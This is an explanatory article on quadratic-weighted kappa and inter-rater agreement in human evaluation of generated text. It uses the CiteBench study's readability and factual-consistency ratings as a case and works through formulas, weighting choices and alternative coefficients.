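# Quadratic-weighted kappa and rater agreement on the factual consistency and readability of generated text

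## Rating generated text by hand, and the study that found the gap

Quadratic-weighted kappa measures how closely two people agree when they score the same items on an ordered scale. Researchers in natural language processing often use it when people score machine-written text, and two qualities often scored are readability and factual consistency. Readability is how easily a person can read and understand the text. Factual consistency is whether its statements agree with a stated standard, which may be a text that a person wrote for the same purpose (a reference text), the document that the machine had to report or summarise (a source text), or the world itself.

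Factual consistency may be harder to rate than readability. In *CiteBench*, Funkquist, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) had three people score short pieces of machine-written scientific text. Agreement on readability was about 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On factual consistency it was 0.42 for one pair of raters and only 0.18 for the other. The authors suggested that consistency is less intuitive, and that future studies might need to define it more strictly or train their raters. The suggestion is sensible, but it rests on 50 pieces of text.

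### Why people still score generated text

Computers can score text far more cheaply than people can. ROUGE, a measure from 2004, counts the words and word sequences that an output (one piece of generated text) shares with a reference text. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of the words instead, so a paraphrase can still earn credit. In *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) point out that a good output may share few words with the reference text, while a false one may share many. For example, if the reference text states that a method improved translation, an output stating that it did not improve translation will match nearly every word.

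Human rating gradually became a standard answer to this problem. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, finds that none of the 25 papers at the main text generation conference in 1990 included a structured quantitative test. By 2010 the wider field had settled on ROUGE and similar word-matching measures, but researchers in text generation still insisted on human judgments. Most of them asked people either to rank a set of texts or to rate texts on a scale.

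Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now write the text and increasingly score it as well. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period.

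But an automatic judge needs checking, usually against human ratings, and only 254 of the 679 papers that used one made that comparison. In a smaller set that Yang and colleagues read by hand, the typical correlation between judges and people was near or below 0.4 for both fluency and coherence. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. If two careful raters give the same output different scores, no automatic judge can match both. Researchers who would like to stop collecting human ratings therefore still need them to check automatic judges, and Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that this role calls for higher standards in human evaluation.

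### Ordered scales, and the reason for a second rater

A five-point scale gives a rater five levels ordered from worst to best, usually with a short description of each. The steps may not be equal in size. For example, the move from "unreadable" to "readable with effort" may be much bigger than the move from "minor errors" to "perfect". Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. About a fifth used a Likert scale (ordered levels with verbal labels) and another fifth used a numeric scale, while others asked for a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two texts.

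One person's scores always reflect both the quality of the outputs and the rater's habits. Someone who dislikes long sentences will mark down outputs that another reader finds clear. These effects can't be separated using one person's scores, so a second person scores the same outputs independently. If the two sets of scores are close, the scores depend less on who gave them.

Counting how often the two raters chose the same level is a poor way to measure their agreement. Two raters who each give a 4 to almost everything will match most of the time even if neither reads the text. A simple count also treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance and weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

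Such agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that repeated or independent ratings of the same outputs give the same result, but not of validity, meaning that the ratings measure the quality they are meant to measure. If two raters judging factual consistency both reward outputs that merely sound confident, their scores may match almost perfectly without measuring factual consistency. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, makes the same distinction and adds the reverse case, in which raters disagree because the text is ambiguous rather than because they rated it badly.

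In Mei and colleagues' sample, only 51% of the papers with more than one rater reported any measure of agreement. Funkquist and colleagues reported theirs, along with the full wording of their scales, so others can debate what their numbers mean.

### The CiteBench task

Scientists describe and cite earlier work in their papers. CiteBench is a benchmark, a shared set of data and tests, for systems that try to write those descriptions automatically. Researchers at Linköping University, the Technical University of Darmstadt and IBM Research presented it in 2023 at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing.

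They defined the task broadly enough to fit four existing datasets. A system receives one or more cited papers, *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, usually as abstracts. It may also receive context from the citing paper, such as its abstract or the sentences around the missing citation text. It then has to produce a citation text *T′* as close as possible to *T*, the human-written text in the citing paper. An accurate description of the cited paper is therefore good only so far as it resembles *T*.

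For the human evaluation, Funkquist and colleagues chose the two datasets whose versions of the task differed most. In Xing, the system receives the abstract of a single cited paper, along with the abstract and surrounding text of the citing paper, and has to write one sentence. In Chen Delve, it receives only the abstracts of several cited papers and has to write a paragraph. The target texts average about 38 words in Xing and 266 in Chen Delve.

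They also picked three systems, the best performer from each of the families that they had tested:

- LexRank, a method from 2004 that writes nothing of its own. It ranks the sentences in its input and copies out the top three.
- A version of the Longformer Encoder-Decoder, a neural network built for long documents, which already had training in summarising scientific articles.
- The same network after further training on the benchmark's own examples.

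The authors drew 25 cases at random from each of the two datasets and ran all three systems on them, which gave 150 outputs. They shuffled the outputs and divided them among three raters, who were also authors. The raters were fluent but non-native speakers of English with a background in computer science and natural language processing.

Using authors as raters is not unusual. Mei and colleagues found it in 13% of the papers that gave any details about their raters. Authors may hope for certain results, but these three knew the field and could easily discuss what the scales meant. If anything, this should have helped them agree.

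### The two scales

Each rater gave every output two scores from 1 to 5. The levels, slightly paraphrased, were these:

| Score | Readability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lacks basic grammatical coherence and is not readable | Has no relation to the reference text |
| 2 | Lacks basic grammatical coherence but is readable with some effort | Is on the same topic, but misses all key aspects and the factual details about the cited papers that go with them |
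| 3 | Is readable but has some major problems of grammar or fluency | Is on the same topic, but misses or misrepresents a few key factual details about the cited papers |
| 4 | Is readable, with only one or two minor problems of grammar or fluency | Is on the same topic and captures all key aspects, but misses some factual details |
| 5 | Is perfectly readable | Conveys the same message and detail as the reference text |

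The raters judged factual consistency by comparing each output with the reference text, the passage from the published paper, and not with the cited paper. The scale therefore doesn't measure whether an output reports its source correctly, as readers will probably assume it does. An output could describe the cited paper accurately and still score a 2 because the human author had chosen to mention something else.

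The two standards can differ widely. LexRank copies whole sentences from its input, so its outputs can hardly contradict that input, yet they averaged only 2.04 for consistency.

Sometimes no system could have done well. Funkquist and colleagues give an example in which the human author remarked that German parse trees (diagrams of sentence structure) tend to be broader and shallower than English ones. The input was an abstract about translation systems for four language pairs, and a system could not have inferred this from it. An accurate summary of the abstract would have missed the point of the reference text entirely. A separate question is whether the scale's five levels have gaps or overlaps that confuse raters.

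### The scores and the agreement

Across all 150 outputs, readability averaged 3.73 with a standard deviation of 1.19, and consistency averaged 2.04 with a standard deviation of 0.84. So the typical output was readable with some errors, and it was on topic but lacked the key points of the reference text. The consistency scores also varied less, which affects kappa however carefully people rate.

The differences between systems were modest. The network without the extra training had the highest overall averages, 3.94 for readability and 2.18 for consistency. The extra training helped on the paragraphs of Chen Delve, where readability reached 4.32 and consistency 2.36. It hurt on the single sentences of Xing, where consistency fell to 1.52.

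To check agreement, rater C, one of the three raters, rescored 50 outputs chosen at random, 25 from those rater A had scored and 25 from those rater B had scored. Only one rater scored each of the other 100. A and B never scored the same outputs, so every agreement figure involves C.

| Pair of raters | Outputs | Kappa, readability | Kappa, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 25 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
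| B and C | 25 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The two pairs of raters have almost the same agreement on readability but very different agreement on consistency. Most of the gap between readability and consistency comes from A and C. Agreement between B and C on consistency is 0.42, only 0.06 below the lower of the two readability figures, and a difference that small means little with 25 outputs in each comparison.

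The authors looked into the low figure and reported in a footnote that C tended to be stricter than A about consistency. They did not report the size of this strictness gap, meaning the difference between the two raters' average scores for the same outputs. They also did not mention a similar gap for readability, or between B and C.

In one sentence, they infer from the discrepancy between the pairs that "consistency is a less intuitive notion" than readability, and that it might need a stricter definition, or training for the raters, in future evaluations. They found that the two pairs differed from each other on consistency, which is not quite the same as finding that raters in general agree less about it. The footnote also allows a more ordinary explanation, which is that A and C may have understood the scale in the same way but C marked more harshly.

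### Old systems, current question

The three systems belong to an older generation, and the errors that lowered the readability score to 3.73 have largely gone, so the scores themselves should not be taken to describe machine writing today. Reiter observes that text from large language models is almost always fluent and readable, which makes rating its readability less useful. Attention has moved to accuracy and omissions, where Reiter thinks traditional rating scales work less well. Comparing the text with a human-written reference is also less useful now, because the machine's version may be better.

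Research on citation text shows the same change. Şahinuç and two colleagues study models that write the entire related-work section of a paper. All three work in the Darmstadt laboratory that helped to build CiteBench, and one is an author of both papers. They count a citation as faithful only if the cited paper's title, abstract and introduction fully support every claim in it. They therefore judge citations against the source text, whereas CiteBench used the reference text. Of the four models they tested most closely, o3-mini, released in January 2025, did best on this measure, but it got every citation right in only 20% of its first drafts. Their 16 human experts worked without a reference text and chose between competing drafts instead of scoring each one from 1 to 5.

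*Related Work and Citation Text Generation* (Li and Ouyang, 2024) lists the qualities that raters have judged in earlier studies of this task. One version of factuality on the list is whether the output contains factual errors. This differs from how much of a reference text the output covers, and two raters might well agree on one but not the other.

The measurement problem has therefore outlived the systems. People still have to decide whether a fluent passage gets its facts right, and researchers still have to decide how much to trust those people when they differ. The diagnosis in CiteBench would be useful if it were correct, since it comes with a remedy. But it combines four claims, and each of them needs its own evidence:

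1. The raters disagreed more about consistency than about readability. In CiteBench this describes three people and 50 outputs, and it depends heavily on one pair.
2. The difference is general, so that other raters with other outputs would also agree less about factual consistency. A single small study cannot establish this, and some later and larger ones found the reverse.
3. A loose definition causes the difference. For this to be right, the raters must have had different ideas of what consistency is. A harsher marker or a narrow range of scores would not be enough.
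4. Stricter wording or training would close the gap. This could fail even if the definition is at fault, because raters might come to agree by judging something simpler than factual consistency, and their scores would then be more reliable but less valid.

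## How quadratic-weighted kappa is computed

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected if their scores were paired at random. It developed from a simpler measure, percentage agreement, which is the share of outputs that both raters scored the same.

### From percentage agreement to kappa

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that percentage agreement can't be compared across studies because some agreement is due to chance, and the amount depends partly on the number of categories. Two people who choose at random between two categories will agree half the time, but with three categories only a third of the time.

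Chance agreement is also higher when one category is very common, such as when raters give almost everything a 4. If 95% of the sentences in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information, two people who label them at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction in 1960. If *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

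κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Cohen calculated *P*ₑ from how often each rater gives each level. If one rater gives level *i* to a share *p*ᵢ of the outputs and the other gives it to a share *q*ᵢ, they would both give it by chance to a share *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, and *P*ₑ is the sum of these products over all the levels.

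The same formula can be written in terms of disagreement, as κ = 1 − (1 − *P*ₒ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), which is easier to extend to ordered scales. Cohen's original kappa treats every disagreement alike. This is reasonable for categories such as "statement" and "request", but on a scale from 1 to 5 it discards information about how far apart the ratings are.

### Adding the weights

In 1968 Cohen added a weight *w*ᵢⱼ for each pair of levels, with larger weights for worse disagreements. If *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of outputs to which the first rater gave level *i* and the second gave level *j*, weighted kappa is

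κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ)

where both sums run over all pairs of levels. Cohen left the choice of weights almost entirely open. Most researchers now choose between two standard sets, linear weights, which grow with the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights, which grow with its square. On a scale with *k* levels, the quadratic weight is

*w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²

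The largest possible distance is *k* − 1, so the weights run from 0 for identical scores to 1 for scores at opposite ends. Some papers and software list the credit for each pair instead, which is 1 minus the weight. On a five-level scale the credits are these:

| Distance between the scores | Credit, unweighted | Credit, linear | Credit, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
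| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divisor (*k* − 1)² has no effect on the result. It appears in every term of both sums, so it cancels, leaving

κ = 1 − (Σ (*i* − *j*)² *o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ (*i* − *j*)² *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ) = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same output. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference when every score of one rater is paired with every score of the other. "Chance" here therefore means that each rater keeps the same set of scores but the scores are no longer linked to particular outputs, not that raters guess blindly among the five levels.

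### Ten outputs worked by hand

Suppose that rater A and rater C score ten outputs as follows. The scores are invented and are not CiteBench data.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

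The two raters agree exactly on four outputs and differ by one step on the other six. The squared differences add up to 6, so the observed disagreement is 6/10 = 0.60.

The same information fits in a 5 × 5 table, with a row for each of A's levels and a column for each of C's. The exact agreements lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| | C: 1 | C: 2 | C: 3 | C: 4 | C: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
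| A: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A: 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The chance table has the same row and column totals, and each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 10. For example, A gave a 2 three times and C gave a 3 three times, so the count expected by chance for that combination is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9.

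| | C: 1 | C: 2 | C: 3 | C: 4 | C: 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| A: 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 |
| A: 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |
| A: 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Adding up the cells by distance gives 2.3 outputs with identical scores, 4.1 with scores one step apart, 2.5 two steps apart, 0.9 three steps apart and 0.2 four steps apart. Multiplying these by the squared distances gives

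4.1 × 1 + 2.5 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.2 × 16 = 25.4

and dividing by 10 gives an expected disagreement of 2.54. So kappa is 1 − 0.60/2.54 = 0.76.

Using the credits gives the same answer, but the calculation is harder to follow. The average credit is 0.96 for the real pairs and 0.84 for the random ones, and Cohen's first formula again gives 0.76. Two raters with these scoring habits would average 0.84 even if their scores were unrelated, so an average credit of 0.96 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

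### Why the three kappas differ

Unweighted kappa for these ten outputs is only 0.22, and linear-weighted kappa is 0.52. All three versions have the same observed disagreement, because every disagreement in the example is a single step and 1 squared is 1. The values differ only because each version weights the disagreement expected by chance differently.

| Version | Average for the same output | Average over all pairings | Kappa |
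|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted (any difference counts 1) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Linear (distance) | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic (squared distance) | 0.60 | 2.54 | 0.76 |

Random pairing would put the two ratings two or more steps apart on an average of 3.6 of the ten outputs. These large disagreements make up 84% of the expected disagreement under quadratic weights, and the real raters had none. The raters therefore look mediocre at matching exactly but very good at avoiding large disagreements.

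Van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, treats these versions as cases of one formula, in which the weight is the distance raised to a power that can vary continuously. A power of 1 gives linear weights, a power of 2 gives quadratic weights, and a power close to 0 gives unweighted kappa. For the ten outputs, kappa rises with the power, and cubing the distances would bring it to 0.90. Quadratic weights always give a higher kappa than linear weights when raters disagree by at most one step, and van Oest reports that they gave a higher kappa in 19 of 20 tables from published work.

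Larger disagreements can reverse this pattern. Suppose rater C had given the last output a 1 instead of a 4, while A still gave it a 5. Exact agreement would remain at 40%, and unweighted kappa would hardly change, from 0.22 to 0.23, but linear-weighted kappa would fall from 0.52 to 0.32 and quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.76 to 0.24. One careless score, or one output that the two raters understood very differently, can therefore account for most of the disagreement in a small sample.

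### What one, zero and negative values mean

Kappa equals 1 only when two raters give identical scores throughout, so raters who use the levels in different proportions cannot reach it. Rater C never gave a 5, so kappa could not exceed 0.92 however these 20 scores were paired.

When quadratic-weighted kappa is 0, observed disagreement equals expected disagreement, but the raters can still often give the same score. They would match on 23% of the ten outputs by chance. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) constructs two sets of ratings on a three-level scale, with exact agreement of 10% in the first and 67% in the second, and kappa is 0 in both. Most of the matches in the second set are at the middle level. When one rater chose the lowest or highest level, the other's scores had the same distribution in either case, so you couldn't infer from them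 which of the two the first rater had chosen.

A negative value means that the raters disagree more than they would if their scores were paired at random. If rater C had given the same ten scores in the opposite order, with the highest going to the outputs that A scored lowest, kappa would be −0.89. A strongly negative value in a real study probably means that one rater reversed the scale. Values just below 0 are less informative, since chance can easily produce them in a small sample.

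### Equal steps, and scales whose levels differ in kind

Squaring the distance between two scores assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts as much as one between 4 and 5. It also assumes that harm grows with the square of the distance, so a two-step disagreement is four times as bad as a one-step disagreement. Linear weights also assume even spacing, but count a two-step disagreement as only twice as bad.

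Real scales may well have uneven steps. On the CiteBench readability scale, for instance, only the step from 2 to 3 separates text that lacks basic grammatical coherence from text that has it.

How much this matters depends on where the raters disagree. For the ten outputs above, counting the step from 2 to 3 as twice as long as the others would barely change kappa, which would still round to 0.76, because observed and expected disagreement would increase in nearly the same proportion. Suppose instead that A's scores stay the same and C matches them on six outputs. On each of the other four, one rater gives a 2 and the other a 3, with each rater giving the higher score twice. Kappa would then be 0.84 with equal steps and 0.67 with the longer step. A and C disagree about the most important distinction on the scale, but kappa with the usual weights doesn't show it.

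The difficulty is greater when the levels do not measure a single quantity. On the CiteBench consistency scale, kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as one step, the same as a disagreement between 3 and 4. The first is a disagreement about the topic, but the second can mean that one rater thinks a sentence is false while the other thinks it is merely incomplete.

Cohen's formula allows any weights, so researchers could set their own. They could make a disagreement between 3 and 4 count heavily if they care about misrepresentation. But they would have to defend their weights, and no other study would have a comparable kappa. Printing the full 5 × 5 table avoids the problem, because readers can see where the raters disagreed and apply their own weights.

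### Does it measure agreement or association?

The main statistical objection to quadratic weights is that they can produce a high kappa for raters who rarely agree exactly. Two sets of scores are associated if high scores in one tend to go with high scores in the other, but they agree only if the scores are the same. Warrens writes that Graham and Jackson raised this problem in 1993, observing that quadratic-weighted kappa tends to behave like a measure of association.

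As an extreme case, suppose one rater gives ten outputs the scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and the other always gives one level more. They never agree, and unweighted kappa is −0.19. Linear-weighted kappa is about 0.38, but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.74, close to the value for A and C, who agreed on four outputs out of ten. An ordinary correlation would be 1, so the constant difference between the raters does lower quadratic-weighted kappa, but not by much.

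Whether 0.74 is too high depends on how the scores will be used. If researchers only want to know which of two systems writes better, and both raters score outputs from both systems, a constant difference between the raters doesn't affect the comparison. The difference matters a great deal if researchers want to discard every output that scores below 3.

Warrens illustrates a stranger result with three versions of an example. Two raters use a three-level scale, and one of them gives the lowest and highest levels equally often. The versions differ only in the number of items that both raters put in the middle level.

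| Items both raters put in the middle | Total items | Exact agreement | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 50 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 100 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Exact agreement almost doubles, but quadratic-weighted kappa stays the same. The squared differences add up to 22 in all three versions, so observed disagreement falls from 0.76 to 0.44 to 0.22 as the number of items grows. But the extra items also pull both raters' scores towards the middle, so expected disagreement falls too, from 1.52 to 0.88 to 0.44, and the ratio of observed to expected disagreement is always one half. Warrens proves that the same thing happens on any scale with an odd number of levels if one rater uses the levels symmetrically, meaning the lowest as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest,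 and so on.

Warrens considers this a failure because agreement on the middle level should count for something. But it is not clearly a failure if the goal is to learn whether raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Artstein and Poesio defend chance correction in general on similar grounds, since matches on one very common category do not show that raters can tell the categories apart. The 71 shared middle scores might reflect careful judgment or a shared habit of defaulting to the middle, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Reporting exact agreement alongside kappa would at least show that the three versions differ.

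### Choosing the weights

Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who wants to report a single number, and they are also fairly intuitive to interpret. A five-level scale can be cut in two at four places, from between 1 and 2 to between 4 and 5. Each cut turns the scale into a yes-or-no question with its own unweighted kappa, and linear-weighted kappa is a weighted average of the four. For the ten outputs, the four kappas are 0.62, 0.58, 0.52 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.52. The last is 0 because rater C never gave a 5, which readers couldn't tell from a single quadratic-weighted value.

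The case for quadratic weights is partly mathematical. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic-weighted kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability for numerical scores. *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, a textbook chapter, shows that an approach from Berry and Mielke and from Janson and Olsson also reduces to weighted kappa with quadratic weights. Researchers who average scores across outputs, as Funkquist and colleagues did, already assume that the levels are equally spaced, so it would be odd for them to reject quadratic weights for that assumption alone.

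Van Oest considers quadratic weights appropriate when only major disagreements are a problem. This is often true of readability, where few people would worry if one rater gave a 4 and another a 5. It is less obviously true of factual consistency, where a one-step difference can mean that the raters disagree about whether the text contains a false statement.

Van Oest warns that researchers can also pick lenient weights to get a higher number, and argues that they should choose the weights before collecting data. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, a 2023 review, recommends reporting both the linear and the quadratic value when some disagreements matter more than others. Reporting both seems the best simple option, because a large gap between the two values shows that most disagreements were small.

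### Other coefficients

Cohen's kappa, weighted or not, applies to two particular raters who score the same outputs. Studies with a different design, or with very uneven scores, often use something else:

- Fleiss's kappa allows more than two raters, and different people may rate different outputs as long as each output gets the same number of ratings. It pools everyone's scores to work out chance agreement. The usual version ignores the order of the levels, so it suits unordered categories better than rating scales.
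- Krippendorff's alpha also pools the scores, and it allows any number of raters and missing scores. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two scores, and squared differences make it very similar to quadratic-weighted kappa.
- The intraclass correlation is for scores that researchers are willing to treat as numbers. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs. James lists six common versions, some for the reliability of one rater's scores and others for the average of several raters. The average is normally more reliable, so a paper has to state which version it used.
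- Gwet's AC2 uses the same weights as weighted kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement, which is more stable when most scores fall at one or two levels.

Artstein and Poesio would probably have preferred alpha for a study like CiteBench. Researchers often have one person score most of the material and a second person check a small part of it. They then want to know whether the procedure would work with other raters, not just how these two compare. Alpha suits that purpose better because it pools the raters' scores, although the choice of coefficient rarely changes the result much.

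The choice of coefficient can change it a great deal. The following values all come from the same 20 scores in the ten-output example:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Fleiss's kappa, unweighted | 0.21 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa, linear | 0.52 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, single rater | 0.78 |
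| Gwet's AC2, quadratic | 0.87 |

A study that reports an AC2 of 0.80 has not necessarily found better agreement than one that reports a kappa of 0.70. The two coefficients measure different things and are based on different assumptions about chance agreement, so there is no fixed conversion between them.

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, found an even wider range when they applied 20 coefficients to four datasets, leaving out those that did not suit the data. For one dataset, in which four raters had judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. Even among coefficients meant for numerical scores, the lowest was 0.10.

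Even values of the same coefficient can be hard to compare. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compared the answers of three language models with a medical consensus, using three categories. Each model agreed with the consensus about 51% of the time, and AC2 was about 0.35 for all of them. However, linear-weighted kappa was 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.15 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.08 for GPT-5.2, because the models differed in how unevenly they used the categories. When the researchers grouped the original five-point scores differently, Gemini 3 Pro ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.6. Quadratic-weighted kappa also tends to rise when a scale has more levels.

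### "Fair", "moderate" and other labels

Papers often translate kappa into words. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch introduced their labels for ranges of kappa to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They gave no evidence that ratings become good enough for any particular purpose at a kappa of 0.41 or 0.61.

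Their own example shows how much the labels depend on the weights. Two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the patients. Calculated from the published table, unweighted kappa is 0.21, linear-weighted kappa is 0.38 and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.52. Agreement on the same diagnoses is therefore only just "fair" without weights but comfortably "moderate" with quadratic weights.

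In current research, the choice of weights can still change how agreement is labelled. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises on a five-point scale. Linear-weighted kappa was 0.58, which the paper calls moderate, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.74, which it calls substantial. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* advises against using one set of labels for all weighting schemes, because some schemes give higher values than others for the same data.

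Conventions are stricter in content analysis, where people sort texts into categories. Researchers there commonly want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. Many computational linguists have adopted these thresholds, but Artstein and Poesio call deciding what level is adequate "little more than a black art" and think weighted coefficients make it even harder. The readability agreement of about 0.50 in CiteBench is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but too low for even a tentative conclusion by the content analysis convention.

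## How the spread of scores, rater strictness and sample size change kappa

Two pairs of raters can differ by the same number of points and still get very different values of quadratic-weighted kappa, because kappa also depends on how much the scores vary, whether one rater is stricter than the other, and which outputs both raters happened to score. In CiteBench, kappa for consistency was 0.18 for one pair of raters and 0.42 for the other, and any of these factors could have had a large effect.

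### Kappa from averages and variances

Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Both kinds of disagreement depend only on each rater's average score, the variance of each rater's scores, and the covariance between the two raters' scores. The covariance is positive if the outputs that one rater scores above average tend to get above-average scores from the other rater too, and close to zero if the two sets of scores are unrelated.

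The average of any squared quantity equals the variance of the quantity plus the square of its average. Here the quantity is the difference between the two raters' scores. To get expected disagreement, we pair every score of one rater with every score of the other. The average difference is then mean₁ − mean₂, and the variance of the difference is variance₁ + variance₂, because pairing everything with everything removes any connection between the scores. So

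expected disagreement = variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²

For the real pairs the average difference is the same, but the variance of the difference is smaller by twice the covariance:

observed disagreement = variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)² − 2 × covariance

Dividing the second by the first and subtracting from 1 leaves

κ = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

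In the ten-output example, rater A's scores average 2.9 with a variance of 1.29, rater C's average 2.7 with a variance of 1.21, and the covariance is 0.97. Kappa is therefore 1.94 / (1.29 + 1.21 + 0.04) = 1.94/2.54 = 0.76, the same as before. The denominator is the expected disagreement from the 5 × 5 table, and subtracting 1.94 from it gives the observed disagreement of 0.60.

These variances divide by the number of outputs, *n*. Many statistics programs divide by *n* − 1 instead, in which case the squared difference between the averages needs an extra factor of *n*/(*n* − 1). *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives this version.

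If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard deviations and *r* is the ordinary correlation between the raters, the formula also splits into three factors:

κ = *r* × 2*s*₁*s*₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) × (*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

The middle factor is 1 when both raters spread their scores equally widely, and the last factor is 1 when their averages are equal. Otherwise each is below 1, so a positive kappa cannot exceed the correlation. For the ten outputs, the correlation is 0.776 and the other two factors are 0.9995 and 0.984, so the difference in spread barely lowers kappa and the difference in averages lowers it only slightly.

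### The same number under other names

Lin published this formula in 1989 as the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how close paired measurements are to being equal. James rates weighted kappa as highly sensitive to imbalance (very uneven use of the levels) and the concordance coefficient as having low sensitivity to it. These ratings can't both be right for quadratic weights, because the two coefficients then give the same value for the same scores.

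The formula also helps explain why Fleiss and Cohen could treat quadratic-weighted kappa as an intraclass correlation. Suppose each score is the sum of the output's quality, the rater's general strictness and random error. Only quality makes the two raters' scores vary together from output to output, so the covariance estimates how much quality varies. Kappa is then roughly the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences in quality between outputs.

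*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) explains that this equivalence needs more than 20 outputs. In its main example, three experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.70, so about 70% of the variation came from differences between the patients, and the rest came from differences in the experts' strictness and other error. Read the same way, a kappa of 0.18 for consistency means that less than a fifth of the variation in the scores came from differences between the outputs.

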